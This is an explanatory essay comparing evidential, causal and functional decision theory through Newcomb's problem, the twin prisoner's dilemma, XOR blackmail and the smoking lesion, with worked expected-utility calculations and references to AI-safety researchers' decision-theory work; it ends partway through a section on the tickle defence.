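# XOR Blackmail and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma: What They Show About Evidential and Causal Decision Theory in AI Systems

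## The two dilemmas and the two theories they test

The twin prisoner's dilemma and XOR blackmail are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent must either cooperate with or betray someone who reasons exactly as she does. In XOR blackmail, an honest forecaster sends her a letter asking for money, worded so that payment is a sign that her house is free of termites. Her choice doesn't affect what her twin does or whether she has termites, but it is excellent evidence about both. Philosophers disagree over whether such evidence should count when one decides what to do. Of the two standard theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT) counts it and causal decision theory (CDT) does not.

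Much of the recent work on these cases comes from artificial intelligence researchers. A program can have any number of exact copies, and someone with its source code may be able to predict what it will do, whereas people rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or anyone who can predict their choices without error.

### Expected utility

Under both EDT and CDT, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

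In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, and −8 to studying and failing. If she has fun instead, passing has a utility of 5 and failing has a utility of −2. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

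Decision theorists say that one act dominates another if it turns out better in some possible states of the world and worse in none. An argument from dominance, which favors an act on these grounds, works only when the states are independent of the acts. A lazier student with the same utilities might argue that she does better by not studying, because she would rather have had the fun whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). Her argument fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies, so she can't hold the result constant while she compares her options.

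The two theories disagree about what "independent" means. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the act occurs would not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The distinction makes no difference in the exam case, since studying is evidence of a pass precisely because it helps cause one. Schwarz defines EDT as the theory that requires probabilistic independence and CDT as the theory that requires causal independence. Defenders of each theory accuse the other side of making something like the student's mistake.

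### Conditioning and intervention

Another way to put the difference is that an agent who weighs an act has to ask what would happen if she did it, and the theories supply different readings of that "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, express the two readings as formulas. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. With V for the value of the outcome, E for its expectation, and a vertical bar for "given", the formulas come to this:

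EDT: choose the act with the highest E(V | observation, act).

CDT: choose the act with the highest E(V | observation, do(act)).

The EDT formula evaluates an act by conditioning on it. The agent supposes that she performs the act, treats this as news, and revises every belief the news bears on, which may include beliefs about the past, someone in another room, or her own character. She then judges how good the world looks given her revised beliefs. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes her as picking "the most auspicious action".

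The "do" in the CDT formula stands for an intervention. It is an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. Pearl represents a situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to their effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts the arrows leading into it and sets the act to the option she is considering. She then recomputes the probabilities of the act's direct and indirect effects and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

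Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervention with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we condition on her taking the $1, we might suspect that she had a reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each, and this can make the smaller bill look attractive. If we intervene, we suppose that she takes the $1 without changing our beliefs about who is nearby, so we expect her to end up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

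Conditioning requires only the agent's probabilities, but it breaks down for an act she is certain she will not perform, because probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore leave such acts out of the comparison. Intervention also requires a causal graph, which somebody has to draw. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this is not straightforward for an artificial agent, because the graph has to show the agent's action as a single node, while a full description would show a great many transistors.

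The two formulas usually agree. If everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it, conditioning and intervention change the same beliefs by the same amounts, as they do for the student and the exam. The theories can disagree only when a choice correlates with something important for some other reason. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* gives as examples a choice that someone else is predicting and a choice made while dealing with a person very like oneself. Philosophers call such cases Newcomblike problems, after Newcomb's problem, which started the argument.

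### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent is offered two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take both or only the opaque box. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent who conditions on taking one box expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she conditions on taking both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore favours one box. An agent who intervenes reasons that her choice cannot change what the predictor did, so the chance that the opaque box is full is the same on both options, and taking both always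 adds $1,000. CDT therefore favours two boxes. Schwarz notes that philosophers have debated the matter for over 50 years "with no consensus in sight".

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The twin version adds that the players think alike. Yudkowsky and Soares set it up with an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason the same way and from the same considerations. The payoffs, in dollars that stand for utility, are these:

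| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent: nothing. Twin: $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent: $1,001,000. Twin: nothing | $1,000 each |

Soares and Fallenstein use smaller payoffs: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if they differ. Their players are identical deterministic programs that always produce the same output from the same input, so it is logically impossible for them to choose differently.

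The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner is offered $1,000, and taking it counts as defecting. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. This yields exactly the payoffs in the table. As in Newcomb's problem, a prisoner can have a sure thousand and may also get a million, and nothing she does now will affect whether she gets the million. The puzzles differ only in the condition for the million, which in Newcomb's problem is that a predictor expects her to leave the thousand and in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that her partner leaves his.

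Lewis closed this last gap by arguing that Newcomb's problem requires only some process whose result would justify a prediction of the agent's choice. The process need not happen before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it, and nobody has to form a belief about the agent. The best such process is a simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks as she does is such a replica, so a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

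Even a poor replica can make the two theories recommend different choices. Lewis calculated that, with these sums, this happens as soon as the agent thinks the process is right more than 50.05% of the time on average. The perfect twin, which Nozick had already described in 1969, is the extreme case and makes the conflict easy to see. Philosophers have since questioned whether every prisoner's dilemma fits Lewis's scheme.

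### XOR blackmail

"XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house. If they have, the damage will come to $1,000,000. She does not know whether the rumour is true. A predictor who is greedy, but has a strong reputation for honesty, finds out and drafts a letter to her. In it the predictor claims to know the truth about the termites and to have sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two things holds:

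- the rumour is false, and she is going to pay the predictor $1,000 upon receiving the letter;
- the rumour is true, and she is not going to pay.

The predictor then forecasts how the agent would respond to the letter and sends it only if the condition is met. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares assume the forecast is never wrong. The agent has opened the letter and must decide whether to pay.

There are two possibilities for the house and two for how the agent would respond, which makes four combinations:

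| Termites? | Would she pay on receiving the letter? | Does the predictor send it? | What she loses in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | $1,000 |
| No | No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | No | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | $1,000,000 |

Someone who would pay gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and someone who would refuse gets it only when her house has them. So once the letter has arrived, paying always goes with having no termites, and refusing always goes with having them. But the house either had termites or didn't before the predictor wrote the letter, so her willingness to pay affects when she gets the letter but can't affect whether she has termites.

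Benja Fallenstein presented the case in November 2014 in *Exploiting EDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Soares and Fallenstein called it "Evidential Blackmail" in a report that later papers date to 2015. Their version has a stock-trading program and a corporate scandal, while the later one has a homeowner and termites. The name "XOR blackmail" was in use by March 2017, when it appeared in MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a blog post announcing *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017). The post presents the problem as new, but Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein credit it in the paper to Soares and Fallenstein. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version under the same title in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

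Yudkowsky prefers to call XOR Blackmail the "termite dilemma" because, as he writes in an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the case "isn't what's normally understood as 'blackmail'". The predictor doesn't threaten to do harm unless the victim pays, as an ordinary blackmailer would, and in Yudkowsky's wording of the letter also denies having put the termites there.

### The verdicts

A third theory has grown up around these cases. Functional decision theory (FDT), which MIRI's researchers proposed in 2017 as a replacement for both of the others, directs an agent to choose the output of her decision procedure that gives the best result, counting every place where someone runs that procedure or accurately predicts it. The verdicts of the three theories are as follows:

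| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Take both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| **EDT** | Take one box | Cooperate | Pay |
| **FDT** | Take one box | Cooperate | Refuse |

Many people think EDT is wrong to recommend paying in XOR blackmail. The agent gives $1,000 to a stranger who has done nothing for her and can do nothing about termites, and all she gets is a reason to believe that her house is sound, which was already true or false. Worse, a predictor who knows that she follows EDT can collect from her whenever her house is sound. In 1981 Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and XOR blackmail is a very pure example of what he meant.

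XOR Blackmail is arguably a better example against EDT than the ones Lewis and his contemporaries had. Lewis used Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since several rival theories, including FDT, also favour one box. Other critics relied on the "smoking lesion", an imaginary condition that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so that giving up cigarettes would be good news but wouldn't prevent cancer. Soares and Levinstein set that case aside because it works only if the agent is unsure of her own desires. An agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing about the lesion from lighting up. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that XOR Blackmail doesn't have this weakness, because an EDT agent pays even when she already knows that she will.

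CDT's contested verdict is to defect in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents who follow CDT get $1,000 each, while two cooperators would get $1,000,000 each. The CDT agent defects even though she knows that her twin will do whatever she does. This verdict has always had serious defenders, which is less true of EDT's verdict to pay the predictor in XOR Blackmail. Lewis held that it is rational to defect however alike the two partners are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

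## The causal view: defect against the twin, refuse the letter

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and a leading defender of CDT, summarizes the theory in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) as the view that agents should choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when those acts indicate bad outcomes that they do not cause. In the two dilemmas, defecting indicates that the twin is defecting too, and refusing to pay indicates termites, but neither act causes the bad outcome it indicates.

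### Effects and signs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between a cause and a sign with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, this is evidence that the second will too, because the coin may favour heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. Someone who has bet on heads for the second toss may be glad to see heads on the first, but she has no reason to pay to make it happen.

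Lewis granted that EDT is simple, elegant and economical, since it makes no mention of causes. He thought it went wrong only in Newcomb problems, and concluded from them that decision theory had to become "more sensitive to causal distinctions". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had already suggested how in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He proposed replacing the probability of an outcome given the act, which EDT uses, with the probability that the outcome *would* follow *if* the agent performed the act.

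The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). They start from the observation that a person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if she performed each act. They then distinguish two quantities that earlier writers had treated as one. An act's "value" measures how welcome the news of it would be, and its "utility" measures how well it would serve the agent's goals. The two usually rank acts in the same order. Gibbard and Harper argue that the agent should go by utility when they don't.

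Statements about what would have happened are awkward when chance is involved. If nobody tossed a certain coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. Lewis avoided the difficulty by using what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what she does now. She may not know which hypothesis is true, but nothing she does now can affect that. She therefore works out how good the act would be under each hypothesis and takes an average, weighted by how probable she thinks each hypothesis is. In Joyce's notation, with A for the act and K for a dependency hypothesis:

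U(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × u(A, K).

Supporters of CDT also appeal to the value of information, the principle that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nielsen (2024) with showing that only CDT respects this principle. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT respects it too, so the argument is clearer against EDT than against FDT.

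### The calculation for the twin

Under Lewis's method, only two dependency hypotheses matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Either the twin cooperates whatever the agent does, or the twin defects whatever the agent does. Any hypothesis on which the agent's choice influences the twin's gets no weight.

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. With Soares and Fallenstein's smaller payoffs, the expected utilities are:

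- Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely the twin is to cooperate or consider how alike they are. An EDT agent who knows that the twin is an exact copy would compare 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, because she revises p to 1 when she supposes that she cooperates and to 0 when she supposes that she defects. CDT keeps p the same in both cases.

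This is an argument from dominance. Imagine that the agent has a friend who can see what the twin has done in the other room and wants the agent to get as much as possible. The friend will hope that the agent defects either way, because defecting gets the agent 3 rather than 2 if the twin has cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the twin has defected. The agent can't hear the friend, but she knows what the friend would advise. It would be odd if she had good reason to ignore that advice, since the friend knows more than she does and wants the best for her.

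Lewis said he called defection "ratting" because he considered it rational. He answered people who refuse to draw lessons from "goofball cases" such as Newcomb's problem by saying that prisoner's dilemmas between people who think somewhat alike are "deplorably common in real life".

Causal theorists don't deny that agents who follow their advice can fare worse than agents who don't. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, whose textbook supplied the exam example, describes a prisoner called Twinky who has been arrested along with her clone. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz says that if Twinky and her clone are rational, they will both confess and serve five years, whereas if they were irrational, they would serve only one. He concludes that they would be better off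 being irrational, but he doesn't think this makes silence rational.

### The calculation for the letter

In XOR blackmail, the causal theorist reasons the same way and refuses to pay, a verdict that far fewer people dispute. Her causal graph has an arrow from the termite infestation to the predictor's decision to send the letter, and another from the letter to her response. The infestation and the payment each have an arrow to her final loss. No arrow leads from the payment to the infestation, which is "upstream" of her act, meaning that it can influence what she does but not the reverse.

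Intervening on her act leaves everything upstream as it was, so her probability of termites stays the same in both hypotheticals, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. If we call that probability q, her expected losses are:

- Pay: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000
- Refuse: q × $1,000,000

Paying loses $1,000 and gains nothing, even if the letter has badly frightened her. An agent who knows that she will refuse can infer from the letter that she has termites, since the predictor writes to refusers only when their houses are infested. Her q is then close to 1, but paying would still only add $1,000 to her losses.

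### Hypotheticals that could never come true

Suppose this agent has refused, and her house does have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares, who call their imaginary CDT agent Carl, ask him what would have happened if he had paid. Carl replies that the letter would still have come, the termites would still have been there, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. But the predictor is infallible and never sends the letter to someone who has termites and would pay, so Carl has described a situation in which it makes a mistake.

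This reasoning does no harm in Carl's case, because he was right to refuse. The critics say it leads to a bad decision in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs of 3 and 0 can arise only if the two players choose differently, which exact copies cannot do. A CDT agent still gives these outcomes weight, and defection looks better only because she does. For example, if she is 99% sure that the twin will defect, she values cooperation at 0.02 and defection at 1.02. Yet she also knows that she will get 2 if she cooperates, so it is strange for her to base her decision on an expected payoff of 0.02.

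The philosopher John Leslie (1991) made an early version of this objection. He imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double must do the same. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the second bird's death. He accepted that it isn't true causation, but held that it guarantees a result just as well. He also thought that Lewis, who had compared a fellow prisoner to a replica, had failed to accept the force of his own points.

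Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT agent to someone who imagines a working calculator displaying 3159 when it adds 6288 and 1048, while the sum remains 7336. The CDT agent similarly imagines her body acting differently while the decision procedure she shares with her twin still gives the same answer as before.

The causal theorist has several replies. One is that an agent can consider a hypothetical without expecting it to happen. Carl doesn't believe that the predictor will make a mistake, and a CDT agent doesn't believe that her twin will choose differently from her. She imagines a difference between them to isolate what her own act contributes. Similarly, an engineer can find out how much a pillar supports a roof by working out what would happen if the pillar were missing and everything else stayed the same, without expecting it to go missing.

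A second reply is that if the agents are deterministic programs, anyone who deliberates has to consider impossible things. Suppose both programs will in fact defect. Then it is as impossible for both to cooperate as for only one to, because either would require a program to depart from its own code. Soares and Fallenstein themselves point out that a deterministic procedure will take exactly one action, that it isn't obvious what it means to ask about the others, and that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning exists yet. Critics who object that CDT considers impossible cases therefore also have to explain why an agent who imagines a different choice should hold fixed the match between the copies rather than the other copy's actual choice.

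Causal theorists also deny that perfect prediction changes anything. Some people would take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor were usually right, but only one if it were certain to be right, because they would then see the choice as one between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, calls that an oversimplification. Someone who takes one box is certain to get the million, but she would still have done better by taking both. Arif Ahmed, who has criticised CDT, agrees that there is no difference in principle between the two cases. According to its abstract on PhilPapers, his *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) treats the feeling that infallibility matters as a cognitive illusion. If he is right, nobody can comfortably defect against a near-copy and cooperate with an exact one when the payoffs in both cases are large, though that leaves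 open which of the two choices to give up.

Schwarz relies on the ordinary meaning of "if". Suppose the box in front of you is empty and nothing you do can affect its contents. If you were to take only that box, you would get nothing. He allows that when the predictor is highly reliable, we can also read the "if" so that our view of the past varies with the choice, and then you would have found a million. He says the causal reading is more natural when the predictor is less reliable. The other reading is therefore most natural with an exact copy, and I doubt that English usage can settle the matter there.

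Dominance cannot settle the dispute either, because each theory has its own notion of dominance, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. If we hold fixed the match between the twins' choices, rather than the other twin's choice, cooperation does better. Schwarz, who defends the causal view, writes of a similar disagreement over blackmail that neither party can prove its judgement right "from neutral premises".

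### Commitment before and after copying

Whether a CDT agent approves of defecting depends on when it considers the question. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that can rewrite its own code. The program has a chance to do so at time 1, and someone copies it at time 2. At time 3 each of the two programs has another chance to rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

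At time 1, whatever the program writes into its code will cause the behaviour of both players. If it goes on using CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. By CDT's standard, it should therefore rewrite itself to cooperate, which means it should stop using CDT in this game.

By time 3 the copies are separate, and neither can affect the other's code. By causal reasoning, a program that did not become a cooperator at time 1 has no reason to become one now, even though its copy would make the same change if it did. A program that still reasons causally but has a removable instruction to cooperate will replace it with an instruction to defect, even though its preferences have not changed since time 1.

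Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT in a similar case. If a programmer can reach only one of the copies after the copying, she should reprogram it to defect. Her change makes the two programs different, so the other copy's choice stays the same and defecting gains 1, as the calculation implies. In their view, CDT goes wrong when both copies have the same opportunity, because it treats them as though someone had already broken the link between them.

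Critics infer that CDT fails by its own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use, so they don't consider a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible a strong candidate. They also think the agent's self-improvement doesn't go far enough. If someone copies a program on Monday and the program rewrites itself on Tuesday, it will arrange to cooperate with any copies made from Wednesday onwards. It will still defect against Monday's copy, because nothing it does on Tuesday can affect that copy. Anyone who holds an old version of its code can exploit this.

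Some causal theorists accept the change of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and, based on a 2015 conversation, Joyce consider it rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. A woman whose house has burned down can wish she had bought insurance last week without concluding that she should pay the premium today. Likewise, the program can make both copies cooperate at time 1 but no longer can at time 3.

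The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fuller version of this defence, using Newcomb's problem. A rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause a favourable prediction. It doesn't follow that taking one box is itself rational. An agent who failed to prepare and now takes both boxes made a mistake in her preparation, but taking both is rational given the situation she is in.

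How well the comparison with insurance works depends on whether an agent should act on evidence about what it cannot affect, which is the point in dispute. Paying a premium today is no evidence that one has been covered since last week, whereas cooperating at time 3 is conclusive evidence that the other copy cooperates too. A causal theorist will reply that cooperating still does not cause the other copy to cooperate, while a critic will say that the evidence is reason enough.

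In the letter case, by contrast, a CDT agent refuses to pay once the letter arrives, and would also bind herself to refuse before the predictor makes a forecast, if she could. She would do so because a policy of paying would cost her $1,000 whenever her house was sound and would never save it from termites.

### Not knowing which copy one is

Some people have argued that a CDT agent can take one box, or cooperate, without giving up CDT. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent in such detail that she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, her choice affects what is in the opaque box, since the predictor fills it only if the simulation leaves the thousand behind.

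Suppose first that the simulation and the real agent both care only about how much the real agent gets. If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to get an extra $1,000,000. On average, taking one box is better by ($1,000,000 − $1,000) ÷ 2, or $499,500. This is an ordinary causal calculation, and taking one box is better whatever she expects her counterpart to do.

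The defence depends on that assumption about what she cares about. Critics reply that the simulation may be as selfish as anyone else, and that it has little to look forward to if the predictor will switch it off as soon as it has chosen. A selfish simulation gains nothing from the real agent's box being full. If the agent is real, taking both boxes gains her $1,000, and if she is the simulation, it makes no difference to her. She therefore takes both boxes, which is better by $500 on average.

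The same thing happens with the twins. Suppose that someone copies a program, that neither the original nor the copy knows which it is, and that both want only the original to do well. With the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, cooperating lowers the original's payoff by 1 if the program is the original. If it is the copy, cooperating raises the original's payoff by 2, either from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 3. Cooperating is better by half a point on average, so CDT recommends it. If each program instead cares only about itself, whichever one it is, the other program's choice is causally independent of its own in either case. The comparison is again between 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so CDT recommends defecting even if the program is completely unsure which one it is.

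Decision theorists generally take an agent's wants as given and ask how she should pursue them. Someone who objected that a simulation ought to care about the person it simulates would be criticizing those wants. The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem for CDT because each agent wants the best for itself.

There are also cases in which the agent knows who she is. If one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, each can tell which she is, and their choices may still match almost every time. A predictor might also work from an agent's genes, or from the record of people like her, without building anything she could mistake for herself. The defence doesn't apply to these cases. It also doesn't change the causal verdict on the letter, which is to refuse. If the agent is real, paying costs her $1,000. If she is the predictor's simulation, her answer affects whether the letter is sent but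 not whether there are termites, and the letter does no harm if she refuses to pay.

Schwarz prefers to change the agent's goals openly, without appealing to uncertainty. If Twinky cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own, she will add the two together. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT now recommends it. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

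## The evidential view: cooperate with the twin, pay the letter

Richard Jeffrey introduced EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). According to *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, he advised agents to choose the act with the highest "news value". Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, summarizes the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An agent who faces her twin would most like to learn that she will cooperate, and an agent who has received the predictor's letter would most like to learn that she will pay.

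### Acts as evidence

Ahmed admits that EDT is stranger than people expect. Most people think advice about how to act should mention the effects of acting, but EDT gives effects no special place. An option matters, in his words, for "what it indicates". Acts can indicate their effects, so an EDT agent still studies for her exams. She gives the same weight to anything else an act indicates, such as a twin in another room doing the same thing.

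His deeper reason is his view that our decision-making is as open to outside influence as our digestion. He rejects the idea that our choices come from some part of us that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. Whatever leads an agent to cooperate, whether her upbringing or her source code, may well lead her twin to cooperate too. A CDT agent ignores this link when she compares her options, whereas an EDT agent uses everything she knows about what accompanies each option.

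EDT is also the simpler theory, as Lewis granted. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz grants that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still argue about what a cause is. Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) adds that EDT gives the same answer however the agent divides the possible states of the world. A CDT agent has to find a division into states that her acts don't influence.

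Ahmed also argues from cases. Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* describes one called Betting on the Past. Alice is confident that her choices are both free and determined by the past. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
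| **Second bet** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

CDT recommends the first bet because it is better by $9 whether or not P is true, and Alice can't affect the past. But she knows that if she takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. Weirich gives the causal theorist's reply, which is that if P is false, Alice would have lost even more on the second bet. A CDT agent similarly defends defection by saying that she would have got nothing if she had cooperated. The case for EDT seems stronger here because the story involves only determinism, without a predictor or duplicate.

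Andy Egan (2007) described a case in which ignoring the evidence an act provides looks dangerous. As *Egan and Agents* retells it, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not at the cost of his own life. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing it, because it relies on his current belief about himself. EDT recommends against it, because pressing would be strong evidence that he was about to die. Evidentialists can't rely too heavily on this example, since Ahmed, in the manuscript *Smokers and Psychos*, denies that it refutes CDT.

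*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an online essay on decision theory for artificial agents, argues that someone could "Dutch-book" an agent whose estimate of what would happen if she acted differs from her estimate given that she does act. This means selling her a set of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. The essay concludes that EDT uses the right estimates, but concedes that EDT agents do "silly things" in a logical puzzle called Troll Bridge, where they refuse to cross a bridge no matter how safe they initially thought it was.

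### How alike the twins must be

EDT recommends cooperation even when the other player is far from an exact copy. Let r be the match rate, the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, and assume for now that it is the same whichever choice she makes. With the million-dollar payoffs, her expected winnings are:

- Cooperate: r × $1,000,000
- Defect: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000

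Cooperating is better if the match rate r is above 0.5005, the figure Lewis found for Newcomb's problem. With the smaller payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3 × (1 − r), or 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better only if r is above 0.75.

The general rule uses four payoffs. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R and the payoff for mutual defection P. If the players differ, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. EDT recommends cooperating when

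r > (T − S) ÷ [(T − S) + (R − P)].

In a prisoner's dilemma, T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half. It is close to one half when mutual cooperation is worth far more than mutual defection and a player gains little by defecting.

EDT recommends cooperating only if the other player is sufficiently more likely to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when she defects. The difference must exceed 0.1 percentage points with the million-dollar payoffs and 50 percentage points with the smaller ones. With an exact copy, it is 100 percentage points. A high match rate alone isn't enough. If two strangers each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other, their choices match about 90% of the time, but neither choice is evidence about the other, so EDT recommends that both defect.

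### The calculation for the letter

Suppose first that the predictor is perfect and the letter has arrived. If the agent conditions on paying, the probability of termites falls to 0 and she expects to lose $1,000. If she conditions on refusing, the probability rises to 1 and she expects to lose $1,000,000. So she pays, and she would pay any sum below $1,000,000.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the demand can far exceed the expected loss. Their stock-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a rumoured scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. Then it receives a message from a researcher who is famous for honesty and has access to its source code. By evidential reasoning, the program should now be willing to pay almost $150 million.

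Payment is evidence about termites only once the letter has come. Before that, people who would pay are just as likely to have termites as people who would refuse. But whether the letter comes depends both on whether the person has termites and on whether they would pay, so once it has come, each fact is evidence about the other. Similarly, a full fuel tank normally tells you nothing about whether a car's battery is dead, but if you know the car won't start, a full tank makes a dead battery more likely.

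The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that forecasts are right 99% of the time and that, before the letter, the agent thinks the chance of termites is 1%. If she pays, an infested house would have brought the letter only through a mistaken forecast, and a sound house would have brought it through a correct one. If she refuses, it is the other way round. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

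- Chance of termites if she pays: (0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.01%
- Chance of termites if she refuses: (0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01), or 50%

The second figure is only 50% because termites are as rare as mistaken forecasts. If she pays, she expects to lose about $1,100 ($1,000 to the predictor and about $100 to termites), compared with $500,000 if she refuses.

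On the evidential view, she should pay even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Paying is worth the $1,000 once it lowers her probability of termites by a tenth of a percentage point, which happens at an accuracy of about 51.3%. At that accuracy, she expects to lose $10,498 if she pays and $10,528 if she refuses.

### The smoking lesion, the tickle defence and ratification

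Evidentialists were dealing with this sort of objection long before XOR blackmail, because of the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. If she treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, she expects $11,000 from smoking and $990,000 from abstaining, the same values as for two-boxing and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. EDT seems to require her to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news.

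The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with the tickle defence, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her own desires. The lesion can make her smoke only by giving her a desire to smoke. Once she has noticed that desire, or "tickle", her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking, which she enjoys. Eells's more sophisticated "metatickle" version requires only that the agent know her own beliefs and desires, without any special sensation.

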